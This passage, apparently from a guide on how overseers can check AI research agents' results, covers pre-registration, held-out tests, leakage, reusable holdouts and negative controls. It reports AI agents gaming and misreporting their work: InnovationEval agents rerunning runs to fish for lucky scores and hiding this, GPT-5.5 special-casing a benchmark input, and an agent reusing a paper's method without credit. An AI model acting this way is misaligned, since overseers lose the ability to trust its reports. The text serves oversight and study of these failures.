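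Bertran and colleagues found that calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Beliefs alone had a larger effect in a later experiment. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a one-paragraph opinion on a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. Agents given opposite opinions tended to report opposite conclusions about immigration, even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real connection, though the gap was then smaller.

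Opinions may have mattered more here because the agents had ten rounds in which to react to their results. In the first round, agents with opposite opinions got nearly identical results on all four questions. A gap opened as they saw results and decided what to try next, and it widened further when they chose which model to report. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration opinion took it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted the model.

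This is good evidence for fixing the analysis before the first result comes in, since nearly all the bias entered after that. But the record has to cover the whole analysis. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed only the quantity the agents were to estimate, and Bertran and colleagues had fixed that quantity from the start.

Reading the reports would not have helped an overseer much. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked a sample of 40, and 31 of those passed with a majority of reviewers. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could easily keep running analyses until one gave that answer.

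The low price also allows another check when it is too late to register anything. For about $100, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed review, and looked at where the results published by human research teams fell among them. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses. An overseer could order the same comparison for an AI agent's claim without following any of the analyses. An extreme result isn't necessarily wrong, but the agent should have to justify the choices that led to it. The comparison depends on which agents the overseer uses and what she tells them, and it will not reveal a mistake they all make.

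### Lucky runs in InnovationEval

The research group Epoch AI caught two agents reporting lucky runs in a test called InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

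Both agents struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs, keeping the best results. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In its final write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

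On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain in the human-written paper. That figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye left out the improvement from repeated runs and adjusted for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, but an overseer can't assume they do.

The write-ups contained few outright falsehoods, but the agents could still gain by repeating runs and reporting only the best results. A pre-registration that fixed the number of runs and required the average of all of them would have removed most of that gain. This would have worked only if the agents could not secretly try runs before registering.

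### Registering after peeking

In a heart trial, the results don't exist until patients have taken the drug for months or years, so a prediction registered before the first patient enrolls is almost certainly a real one. An AI agent, however, may be able to run its whole experiment in ten minutes. It can then look at the result, register a "prediction" of it, and run the experiment again with the same random settings. The time-stamp will be genuine and earlier than the official run, but it only proves that the text existed on a certain date, not that the author didn't already know the answer.

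Vaccaro argues that low cost makes registering an experiment in advance more necessary, because it lets researchers try many versions and report one. Vaccaro tested whether AI models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In a 2023 paper that Vaccaro quotes, John Horton and colleagues doubted that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. But rerunning one version would probably confirm its result without showing how results vary across the other versions.

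To address peeking, Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to declare that they have not yet begun collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but expects the risk of exposure to deter them. That expectation is reasonable for people with reputations to protect, but the requirement is much weaker protection against agents like those in InnovationEval, which left their repeated runs out of the write-up or barely mentioned them.

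A firmer solution is to control something the agent needs to produce the result. The overseer can keep the test data and hand it over only after the agent has registered its prediction. For a training experiment, she can draw the random settings herself, at random, once the prediction is registered. The agent can practise as much as it likes beforehand, and if its method works, the practice will have made its prediction more accurate. But if it found one lucky run in twenty and registered a gain of two points, five runs with her settings will almost certainly average far less.

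She should also get the list of completed runs from whoever operates the computers, not from the agent. This lets her see whether the agent ran the official test more than once, which would give it extra chances to pass by luck.

Keeping the data away from the agent during the project is not always enough, because the results may already be in the language model's training data. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues caught some agents repeating the published findings of a well-known study of football referees instead of analysing the data. Epoch AI saw a similar problem in InnovationEval when it tried newer models, whose training data probably included the paper they had to match. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of the paper's technique, and its write-up never mentioned the source. However early an agent registers a prediction about a published result,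 the prediction may be recalled from training, so the overseer needs data that was unpublished when the model was trained.

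## Does the result hold on data the AI has not seen?

Suppose the overseer pays teachers to write 1,000 exam questions that have never been online. She can use them to check whether the method in the sixty-page paper reaches the usual quality with a quarter of the computing power. The agent hands over its training program. An engineer trains one model with it and another with the usual program, and both models answer the questions. The agent never sees the questions and gets only one attempt. The overseer can then compare the two scores without knowing anything about the method.

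She does have to allow for luck in which questions the teachers wrote. If both models can answer about 70% of questions like these, each score will typically be off by about one and a half points, and the gap between the scores by about two. A gap of five points would therefore be good evidence that the new method is worse. To have a good chance of detecting a gap of one point, she might need as many as 33,000 questions.

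A single test on new questions can expose several errors. A lucky run, a mistake in the agent's scoring and a method fitted to the agent's test questions all tend to produce a lower score on new questions than the agent reported. But the questions have to be new to the method, and researchers often get this wrong without noticing.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when information from the test gets into training, or when the test gives a model information it would not have in real use. For example, medical researchers with few cases of a rare disease sometimes copy those cases to balance their data. If they do this before they set aside the test patients, some patients will be in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by having memorized them.

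In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The true number of affected papers is probably higher, since most reviewers did not read the code.

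In most scientific work, the researcher has all the data from the start and can easily mix the training and test data by accident. An overseer can prevent many kinds of leakage by keeping the test data herself, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do until the end.

Testing on held-out data doesn't catch every error. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether each patient took drugs for high blood pressure. The overseer's held-out patient records would list the same drugs, so the model would pass her test and still be useless for new patients. To catch this, she has to ask what information the model uses and whether a doctor would have it at the time. When the data are a hospital's tissue images, she should also hold back all the images from some patients, because a random tenth of the images would include many from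 patients whose other images are in the training data.

### Results far better than anything before

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared their code. Four of these papers claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four papers, and all four errors were forms of leakage. In one case, the researchers had filled gaps in their data using the training and test data together.

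After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Leading journals had published all four, and a reader could have found the errors only by going through the code. But an outsider who knew only how well earlier methods had done could have identified these four papers as suspect.

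Twelve papers are a small sample, and a real breakthrough also looks far better than anything before it. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins much more accurately than any earlier program. It was tested in a competition on shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so leakage was an unlikely explanation. An overseer who sees a sudden jump should check whether the agent had access to the test data. If it did, she should run a new test before believing the result.

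### Test questions in the training data

A language model that was trained on a public test question may answer it from memory. This is called contamination. The safest remedy is to write new questions, as the overseer did. She can also compare a model's score on a public test with its score on new questions of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model memorized some of the public answers.

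Developers can also train a model on imitations of the test. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for harmful behaviour by AI agents. The model misbehaved much less on that test, but it did no better in held-out audits. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

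### Using the same test too often

Even new questions become a less reliable test the more often they are used. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the agent submits 100 methods that only guess, each giving an arbitrary but fixed answer to every question. A method will typically get 500 right, give or take √(1000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16 questions, or 1.6 percentage points. The best of 100 such methods usually beats the average by about two and a half times that margin, or 4 points. It will therefore score about 54% on this test, but only about 50% on a fresh set of questions.

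More guessing raises the best score only slowly, since the best of 10,000 methods would score about 56%. An agent that learns from its scores can do much better. It can reverse the answers of every method that scored below 50%, so that nearly all 100 methods score slightly above 50%, and then take a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 60% on the same test, or about 79% with 1,000 methods. It will still score 50% on new questions, because the agent has only used its scores to work out answers to this test.

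Researchers can do something similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes/no label. They used half of the records for training and held out the rest. Following a common procedure, they kept the columns that seemed related to the label in both halves and built a prediction from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, although nothing could really do better than 50%. The mistake was to use the held-out records both to choose the columns and to score the result.

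### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program that controls the researcher's access to the held-out data. The researcher submits a method, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, for example within four points, the program reports only the training score. The researcher then learns that the method does about as well on the held-out data, but almost nothing else about that data. If the scores are further apart, the program reports the held-out score with a little random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy reports, the program stops reporting scores.

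The program also adds noise to the cut-off between "close" and "far apart". The noise hides the effect of any single record, an idea Dwork and colleagues took from research on protecting privacy in databases. Without the noise, an agent could learn about individual records by submitting many slightly different methods.

Under this arrangement, a researcher can check a huge number of methods as long as few of them overfit the training data. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with the program in place, the false 63% disappeared. That experiment used 10,000 records and settings too loose for their mathematical guarantee to apply. With 100 submissions and a budget of ten, their formula requires about 55 million held-out records to guarantee a 95% chance that every answer is within five points of the truth.

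An overseer with 1,000 questions can use a simpler rule, based on a second method in the same paper. She sets a pass mark, tells the agent only "pass" or "fail", and retires the questions after the first pass. If the pass mark is 55%, a method that guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of passing. Over twenty attempts, the chance that at least one passes by guessing is at most about 2%. Because the agent gets the same reply after every failure, it could have written all twenty methods in advance, and it can't work out the answers as it did with the majority vote.

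### A kernel that needed positive numbers

Hidden test data must also differ from the visible data in the right way. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write programs for KernelBench, the Stanford benchmark for fast graphics-chip code. One task is to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, to a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers. The benchmark filled the table with random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct answer was always the table unchanged.

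OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the table had a specific size and, if so, returned it unchanged. The program passed the benchmark's test and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. The chip would need at least 2.7 milliseconds just to read the table and write the answer, so comparing the program's running time with this hardware limit would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

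Zhang and colleagues kept the table size the same and tested each program on the original numbers, on numbers three times as large, on numbers a hundred times smaller, and on the originals with their signs reversed. The reversed signs exposed this program's shortcut. New random numbers between 0 and 1 would not have exposed it, and neither would tables of other sizes, because the program contained a proper version of ReLU for those.

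The hidden tests also caught honest mistakes, such as a formula that lost accuracy on larger numbers. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one AI model wrote a program that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from letting PyTorch use the chip's faster arithmetic, which made the comparison fairer. The hidden tests accounted for less of it.

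Zhang and colleagues had two AI models read the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch, then checked the suspicious ones by hand and found four that cheated by exploiting the test inputs. They also point out that an agent could anticipate a fixed set of four changes. If it learned which change it had failed, it could fix the program for that case alone.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used several kinds of held-out test to check alignment research by AI agents. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. For each one, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, using small open models with 2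 to 7 billion parameters.

The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise them. Chen and colleagues held out one more benchmark. They did not tell the agents its name, and they stored its data in a separate computer account that the agents could not read. The agents submitted trained models and got back only overall scores, so they never saw a test question. They also had to describe each method in a short paper before training and could not change it afterwards.

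| Failure | What the model does wrong | How the held-out test differed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | New dataset, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | New kind of trick and a different grader |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | Model works as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
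| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | New reasons to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against a text |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Another regulation from the same benchmark |
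| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Adventure games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raises the score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by doing well on only one.

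For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each failure to test further. That made the benchmark a less fair test of the chosen methods, because a top score can be partly luck, as with the best of 100 guessers, who scores 54%. They therefore relied on two other tests that they had not used to choose the methods.

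One was Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents situations, talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, but by widely varying amounts. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest possible rating. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way. The agents' best method for deception had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks they could see, so an overseer who knew only that figure would have expected a much larger improvement.

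The other test applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. This is useful evidence because the test changes the model as well as the questions.

### What the agents needed to see

The agents' methods carried over to new tests partly because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks that the team had not been scored on, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse by 11.9%. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark also improved on their own benchmark but made almost no difference, on average, to the others.

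A method could also improve slightly on the visible benchmarks but do worse in the audit. One of the weakest deception methods that still counted as an improvement got an audit rating of 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking got 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So searching for higher scores may have added little after the halfway point. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they treat this as an open question.

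Some methods made the models worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues checked three general abilities and rejected any method that clearly damaged one, but their samples were so small that only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. For all ten failures, the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check ruled out a collapse, but it could not show that the models were as capable as before.

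Models can also look safer by refusing to help. In a week-long run on a larger model, agents worked on ten safety problems at once, and their best valid submission scored about 22 points. Another scored 48, but it refused more harmless requests. Testing on more held-out harmful requests would not have revealed the problem, because a model should refuse those. Chen and colleagues caught it because they had also measured how often the model refused harmless requests.

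Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, as the agents in InnovationEval had done. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format. None of the 39 became a method they reported, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents' methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150.

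The study covers only failures that researchers can already measure with benchmarks or automatic audits. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not apply to more open-ended alignment research, where nobody has a reliable test. They also say that even good scores are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in real use. They did not test whether the improvements last after a lot of further training on other tasks.

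They did make an early attempt with a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri rating itself, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

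### New data from the same source

Most held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they only show how well a method works on data from that source. Kapoor and Narayanan describe models that learned to detect pneumonia in images from one hospital but failed on images from another, because the two hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways. Testing on held-out images from the first hospital would not have revealed this failure.

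Methods found by AI research agents can also work less well outside the setting in which they were developed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how much of the strong model's potential it unlocked. The Decoder reported that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five. The weak and strong models in these experiments had 0.5 or 4 billion parameters. The agents' ideas only partly carried over to held-out maths and coding problems. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the system it uses to train its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

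An overseer can get more from the same effort by holding back a whole condition instead of a random sample. She could keep back one hospital, the most recent year, or a larger size of model, depending on where she plans to use the result. (Changing conditions to test the agent's explanation is a separate check.)

For the sixty-page paper, model size is the condition that matters most. The pre-registered test used models with 1 billion parameters, and the overseer wants to use the method on a far larger one. She could train one pair of models with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, again giving the new method 30% of the usual computing power. That would take about three and a half days on 128 H100 chips, within the week she has. Chance is more likely to affect the result from one pair than from five, and the model in the paper is still ten times larger. But if the saving has already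 disappeared at 10 billion parameters, she will know before spending a hundred times as much on the full run.

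## What cheap consequence would expose a wrong explanation?

A method can pass a held-out test even if its author is wrong about why it works. Suppose the saving in the sixty-page paper holds at 10 billion parameters, and the overseer now wants to train a model ten times larger, partly on text from other sources. No test has covered that run, so she has to judge whether the saving will carry over mainly from the paper's explanation, that it comes from training on easy texts before hard ones.

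She can ask the agent what should rise, fall or disappear if she changed one thing. Shuffling the texts should remove the saving, and the agent might add that putting the hard texts first would make training slower than usual. She records the answer, then has an engineer run the shuffled version. Five shuffled runs of the 1-billion-parameter model, each with 30% of the usual computing power, would take about two hours on 64 chips.

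She should also ask what a rival explanation predicts. Perhaps the agent threw out garbled pages while sorting the texts, and the saving comes from the cleaner text. Shuffling the texts would distinguish the two explanations, because the saving would remain if it came from cleaner text. Training on twice as much text wouldn't help her choose between them, since both predict a better model. The most useful prediction is one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called a risky prediction. If the overseer can't think of a rival explanation, she can tell a second agent to assume the first is mistaken and suggest one.

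### Emily Rosa and therapeutic touch

In the 1990s, many nurses practised therapeutic touch, moving their hands a few centimetres above a patient to find and correct disturbances in a "human energy field". Rosa, Rosa and colleagues (1998), in *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch*, collected 853 reports that dealt with or mentioned the practice. As far as they knew, nobody had tested whether practitioners could feel the field.

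Emily Rosa designed such a test for a school science fair when she was nine. A practitioner put both hands through holes in a screen, palms up. Emily flipped a coin to choose one of the hands, held her own 8 to 10 centimetres above it, and asked which hand was nearer to hers. Someone who could feel the field should be right every time, compared with half the time for someone guessing.

She tested 21 practitioners with between 1 and 27 years of experience. They chose correctly in 123 of 280 tries, or 44%. The team had set the pass mark in advance at eight out of ten. A guesser has about a one in 18 chance of reaching that, so luck alone should have produced one or two passes in the 28 sets of ten tries. One practitioner scored eight, then six on a retest.

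The team also tested the screen with seven people who had no training in therapeutic touch, to make sure that warmth or moving air did not reveal where Emily's hand was. If these people had done better than chance, a high score from a practitioner would have meant little.

After hearing their scores, the practitioners offered explanations. Some said that Emily's hand left a "memory" behind, which made later tries harder. But in the first series they had done no better on their first tries, getting 7 of 15 right. Others said they should have been allowed to feel her field beforehand. In the second series the team let them do this and choose which hand she would use. They got 41% right, compared with 47% in the first series. An overseer can treat an agent's excuses the same way, by changing the test to meet the objection and running it again.

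Supporters pointed out that Emily's mother, one of the authors, was a longtime critic of the practice. Her opinions could hardly have lowered a score that depended on a coin toss, unless someone recorded it wrongly. A more serious objection came from Cynthia Hutchison of Healing Touch International, who said that practitioners did not need to feel energy, according to Relias Media's *Study by Nine-Year-Old Debunks Therapeutic Touch, Stirs Controversy*. But all the participants had described the sensations they used to find the field.

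The test is strong evidence against the explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether patients feel better. A patient may well relax when a nurse spends 20 minutes with them, whether or not an energy field exists. Rosa and colleagues concluded that further professional use was unjustified, partly because of the lack of well-designed studies showing a benefit.

### Working results, wrong physics

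AI agents can also get a working result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulated light sensor buried in ice. They had to distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives, by the arrival times of the light the particles produced. The agents could send particles past the sensor at distances of 10 to 25 metres.

A muon flies in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so the sensor records a sharp burst from one short stretch of its path, followed by a few late photons. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first therefore distinguishes the two well. At 10 metres, this share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

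Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Some agents got only the research question, while others also got a five-step checklist, the correct measure, or a partly false background note. All five Opus agents that got the correct measure used it properly, but none of the five that got only the question found it.

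In seven of the 28 episodes, the agent's result held up on the data it had presented, but its physical explanation was wrong. Three of these agents made the same mistake of counting photons in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own time span, instead of in a fixed window of one nanosecond. At 10 metres, this measure averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper burst than light from muons, when the opposite is true.

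The gap actually came from the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event only 14, so the electron event was more likely to include a very late photon. Suppose nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 20 nanoseconds. If one more arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the time span is 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all of them. Without that late photon, the first quarter is only 5 nanoseconds and contains far fewer. At 25 metres, both kinds of event had about four photons, and the measure was 0.51 for both.

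The tie looks like exactly the kind of failure an overseer would hope to find. But the three agents had noticed the gap shrinking with distance and had limited their claims accordingly, so the tie contradicted nothing they had said. To expose the mistake, Eulig calculated the one-nanosecond share from the same events and found that muons, not electrons, had the sharper burst. An outsider could not have made this check, because it requires knowing the correct measure already. (Discarding photons at random until both kinds of event had equally many might have helped. If Eulig is right about the cause, most of the gap would then disappear. But an outsider would first have to suspect the photon counts.)

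### Testing the rule at another distance

The other four agents measured the spread of the arrival times, and each gave a general reason why one particle's light should be more spread out. Eulig turned each reason into a signed prediction, which states only which of two numbers should be larger, and found that each prediction failed at a distance the agent had not used to support its claim.

| Agent | Its explanation | Spread where the prediction failed |
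|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The muon's path spreads its light over 10–15 ns | At 10 m: muons 6.7 ns, electrons 6.5 ns |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The electron's shower always makes its light more spread out | At 20 m: electrons 9.1 ns, muons 10.3 ns |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The angle of the muon's light makes it more spread out | At 10 m: muons 4.3 ns, electrons 6.0 ns |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the partly false note | The muon's long path makes its light more spread out | At 25 m: muons 8.0 ns, electrons 8.9 ns |

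In the first row, the muons were barely ahead at the distance where the agent's explanation implied the largest gap, and their spread was well below the 10 nanoseconds the agent had claimed. This agent had also received the partly false note and rejected the false claim in it, but it then failed to check its explanation against its own results.

An overseer could make this check without knowing any physics, by asking the agent which number should be larger at a new distance and then comparing the two. In all four cases, the agent's tables already contained the numbers.

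She would need enough data, though. The last prediction in the table failed by chance. When Eulig combined all the runs, muon light was more spread out at 25 metres, as the agent had predicted. But each run had only 50 events per particle, and the order was reversed in 5 of the 26 runs at that distance, so this true prediction would fail about one time in five if she checked it with a single run. The agent's explanation was still wrong, because the spread comes mainly from a few late photons and not from the length of the muon's path, but the check flagged it by luck. Repeating the run several times would make such chance failures much rarer.

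Eulig designed both checks after deciding which episodes had wrong explanations. Together they flagged all seven, but this doesn't show how many they would catch in new work. All the episodes used the same simulation, and one person judged them. Even a well-designed check of this kind will pass a wrong explanation that makes the right prediction in every case somebody tries.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests how well AI agents analyse data from simulated particle collisions. Each simulated world uses one of 13 versions of the detector, 12 of which distort the measurements in ways the designers keep secret. The Higgs boson, the particle the agents look for, can have a different mass in each world, so an agent can't simply report the published value. Some worlds may contain no signal, and an agent that finds one there has made a mistake.

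### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A negative control applies an analysis to a case where there is no signal to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a famous example from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small blocks, and if researchers test each one separately without correcting for the number of tests, some will appear to respond by chance.

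Many researchers trying to explain how neural networks work have used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. If the network labels an image "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones. Such a network can't recognise birds, so the map should change a lot.

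For two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network. Two other methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but learn nothing useful from. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

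Someone with no training in machine learning could compare the maps from before and after randomisation, but might misjudge them by eye. With some methods, the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers of the network, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels it marked as counting for the answer and which against. The overseer should therefore ask for a numerical comparison as well as the pictures.

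A sound method can also fail a negative control. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argued that the result depends on the images. If an image contains one object, a good explanation and a simple outline may highlight the same thing. The reply used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one. When a method fails a control, the overseer should ask whether a sound method could have passed it.

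### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have recently run similar controls on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a language model. The model's internal state at each word is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept.

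To score an entry, one AI model reads passages that activate the entry and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". Another model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the entry. Researchers have often treated good predictions as evidence that the entry represents something the language model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models whose weights were random numbers. In many cases, especially with larger models, the entries scored about as well as those from trained models. To check that the score could be low, the researchers also fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the score fell close to chance.

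A random network can still react consistently to a particular word, and an entry that stands for a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to depend on one or a few words. In trained networks, entries from later layers depended less on single words, so training added something that the usual score did not measure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they kept every dictionary entry close to its random starting point throughout training. For one common design, the descriptions of these entries scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained dictionary.

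This version was an imperfect negative control because each entry could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which left considerable room for learning. On another common design, the nearly random dictionary captured 79% of the variation in the model's internal states, compared with 85% for the normal one. When Korznikov and colleagues held the entries completely fixed, the figure fell to 58%, so this measure did detect some of the learning.

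Other scores didn't distinguish random dictionaries from normal ones. In one test, the researchers looked for the single entry that best identified a concept, such as whether a review is positive. At one setting, a dictionary with completely fixed random entries scored 0.70, the same as a normal one. The dictionary had 73,728 entries, so some were bound to match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of control, training four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data they had built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as proof that the tool doesn't work.

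If an agent reports that it has found the part of a model responsible for deception, the overseer can ask it to repeat the analysis on a randomised copy of the model. If the score on the copy is nearly as high, the original score means little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons like this throughout the field, but calls them a low bar. Several incompatible explanations of the same network may all do better than they would on a random one.

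### A formula for gluons

A formula that an AI model guessed in early 2026 has passed tests like these. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate a number called an amplitude to work out how likely gluons are to interact in a given way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. According to a standard textbook argument, the simplest part of the amplitude is zero when there are more than three gluons and exactly one is minus.

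In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified the expressions for one group of cases, found a pattern, and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which an internal version of the model proved in about 12 hours. The physicists spent a week going through the solution and writing it up, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

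They checked the formula against two older results. One was a recursion, published in 1988, that builds the amplitude for many gluons from results for fewer. The other was that as one gluon's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude must approach the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor, which here is always 1, 0 or −1. A wrong guess would very probably have failed at least one of these checks.

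A non-physicist could repeat part of this. For the cases the formula covers, each gluon is just a pair of numbers, and the formula uses only plus and minus signs. For two gluons i and j with pairs (a, b) and (c, d), let s(i, j) be +1 if bc − ad is positive and −1 if it is negative. For four gluons the formula is

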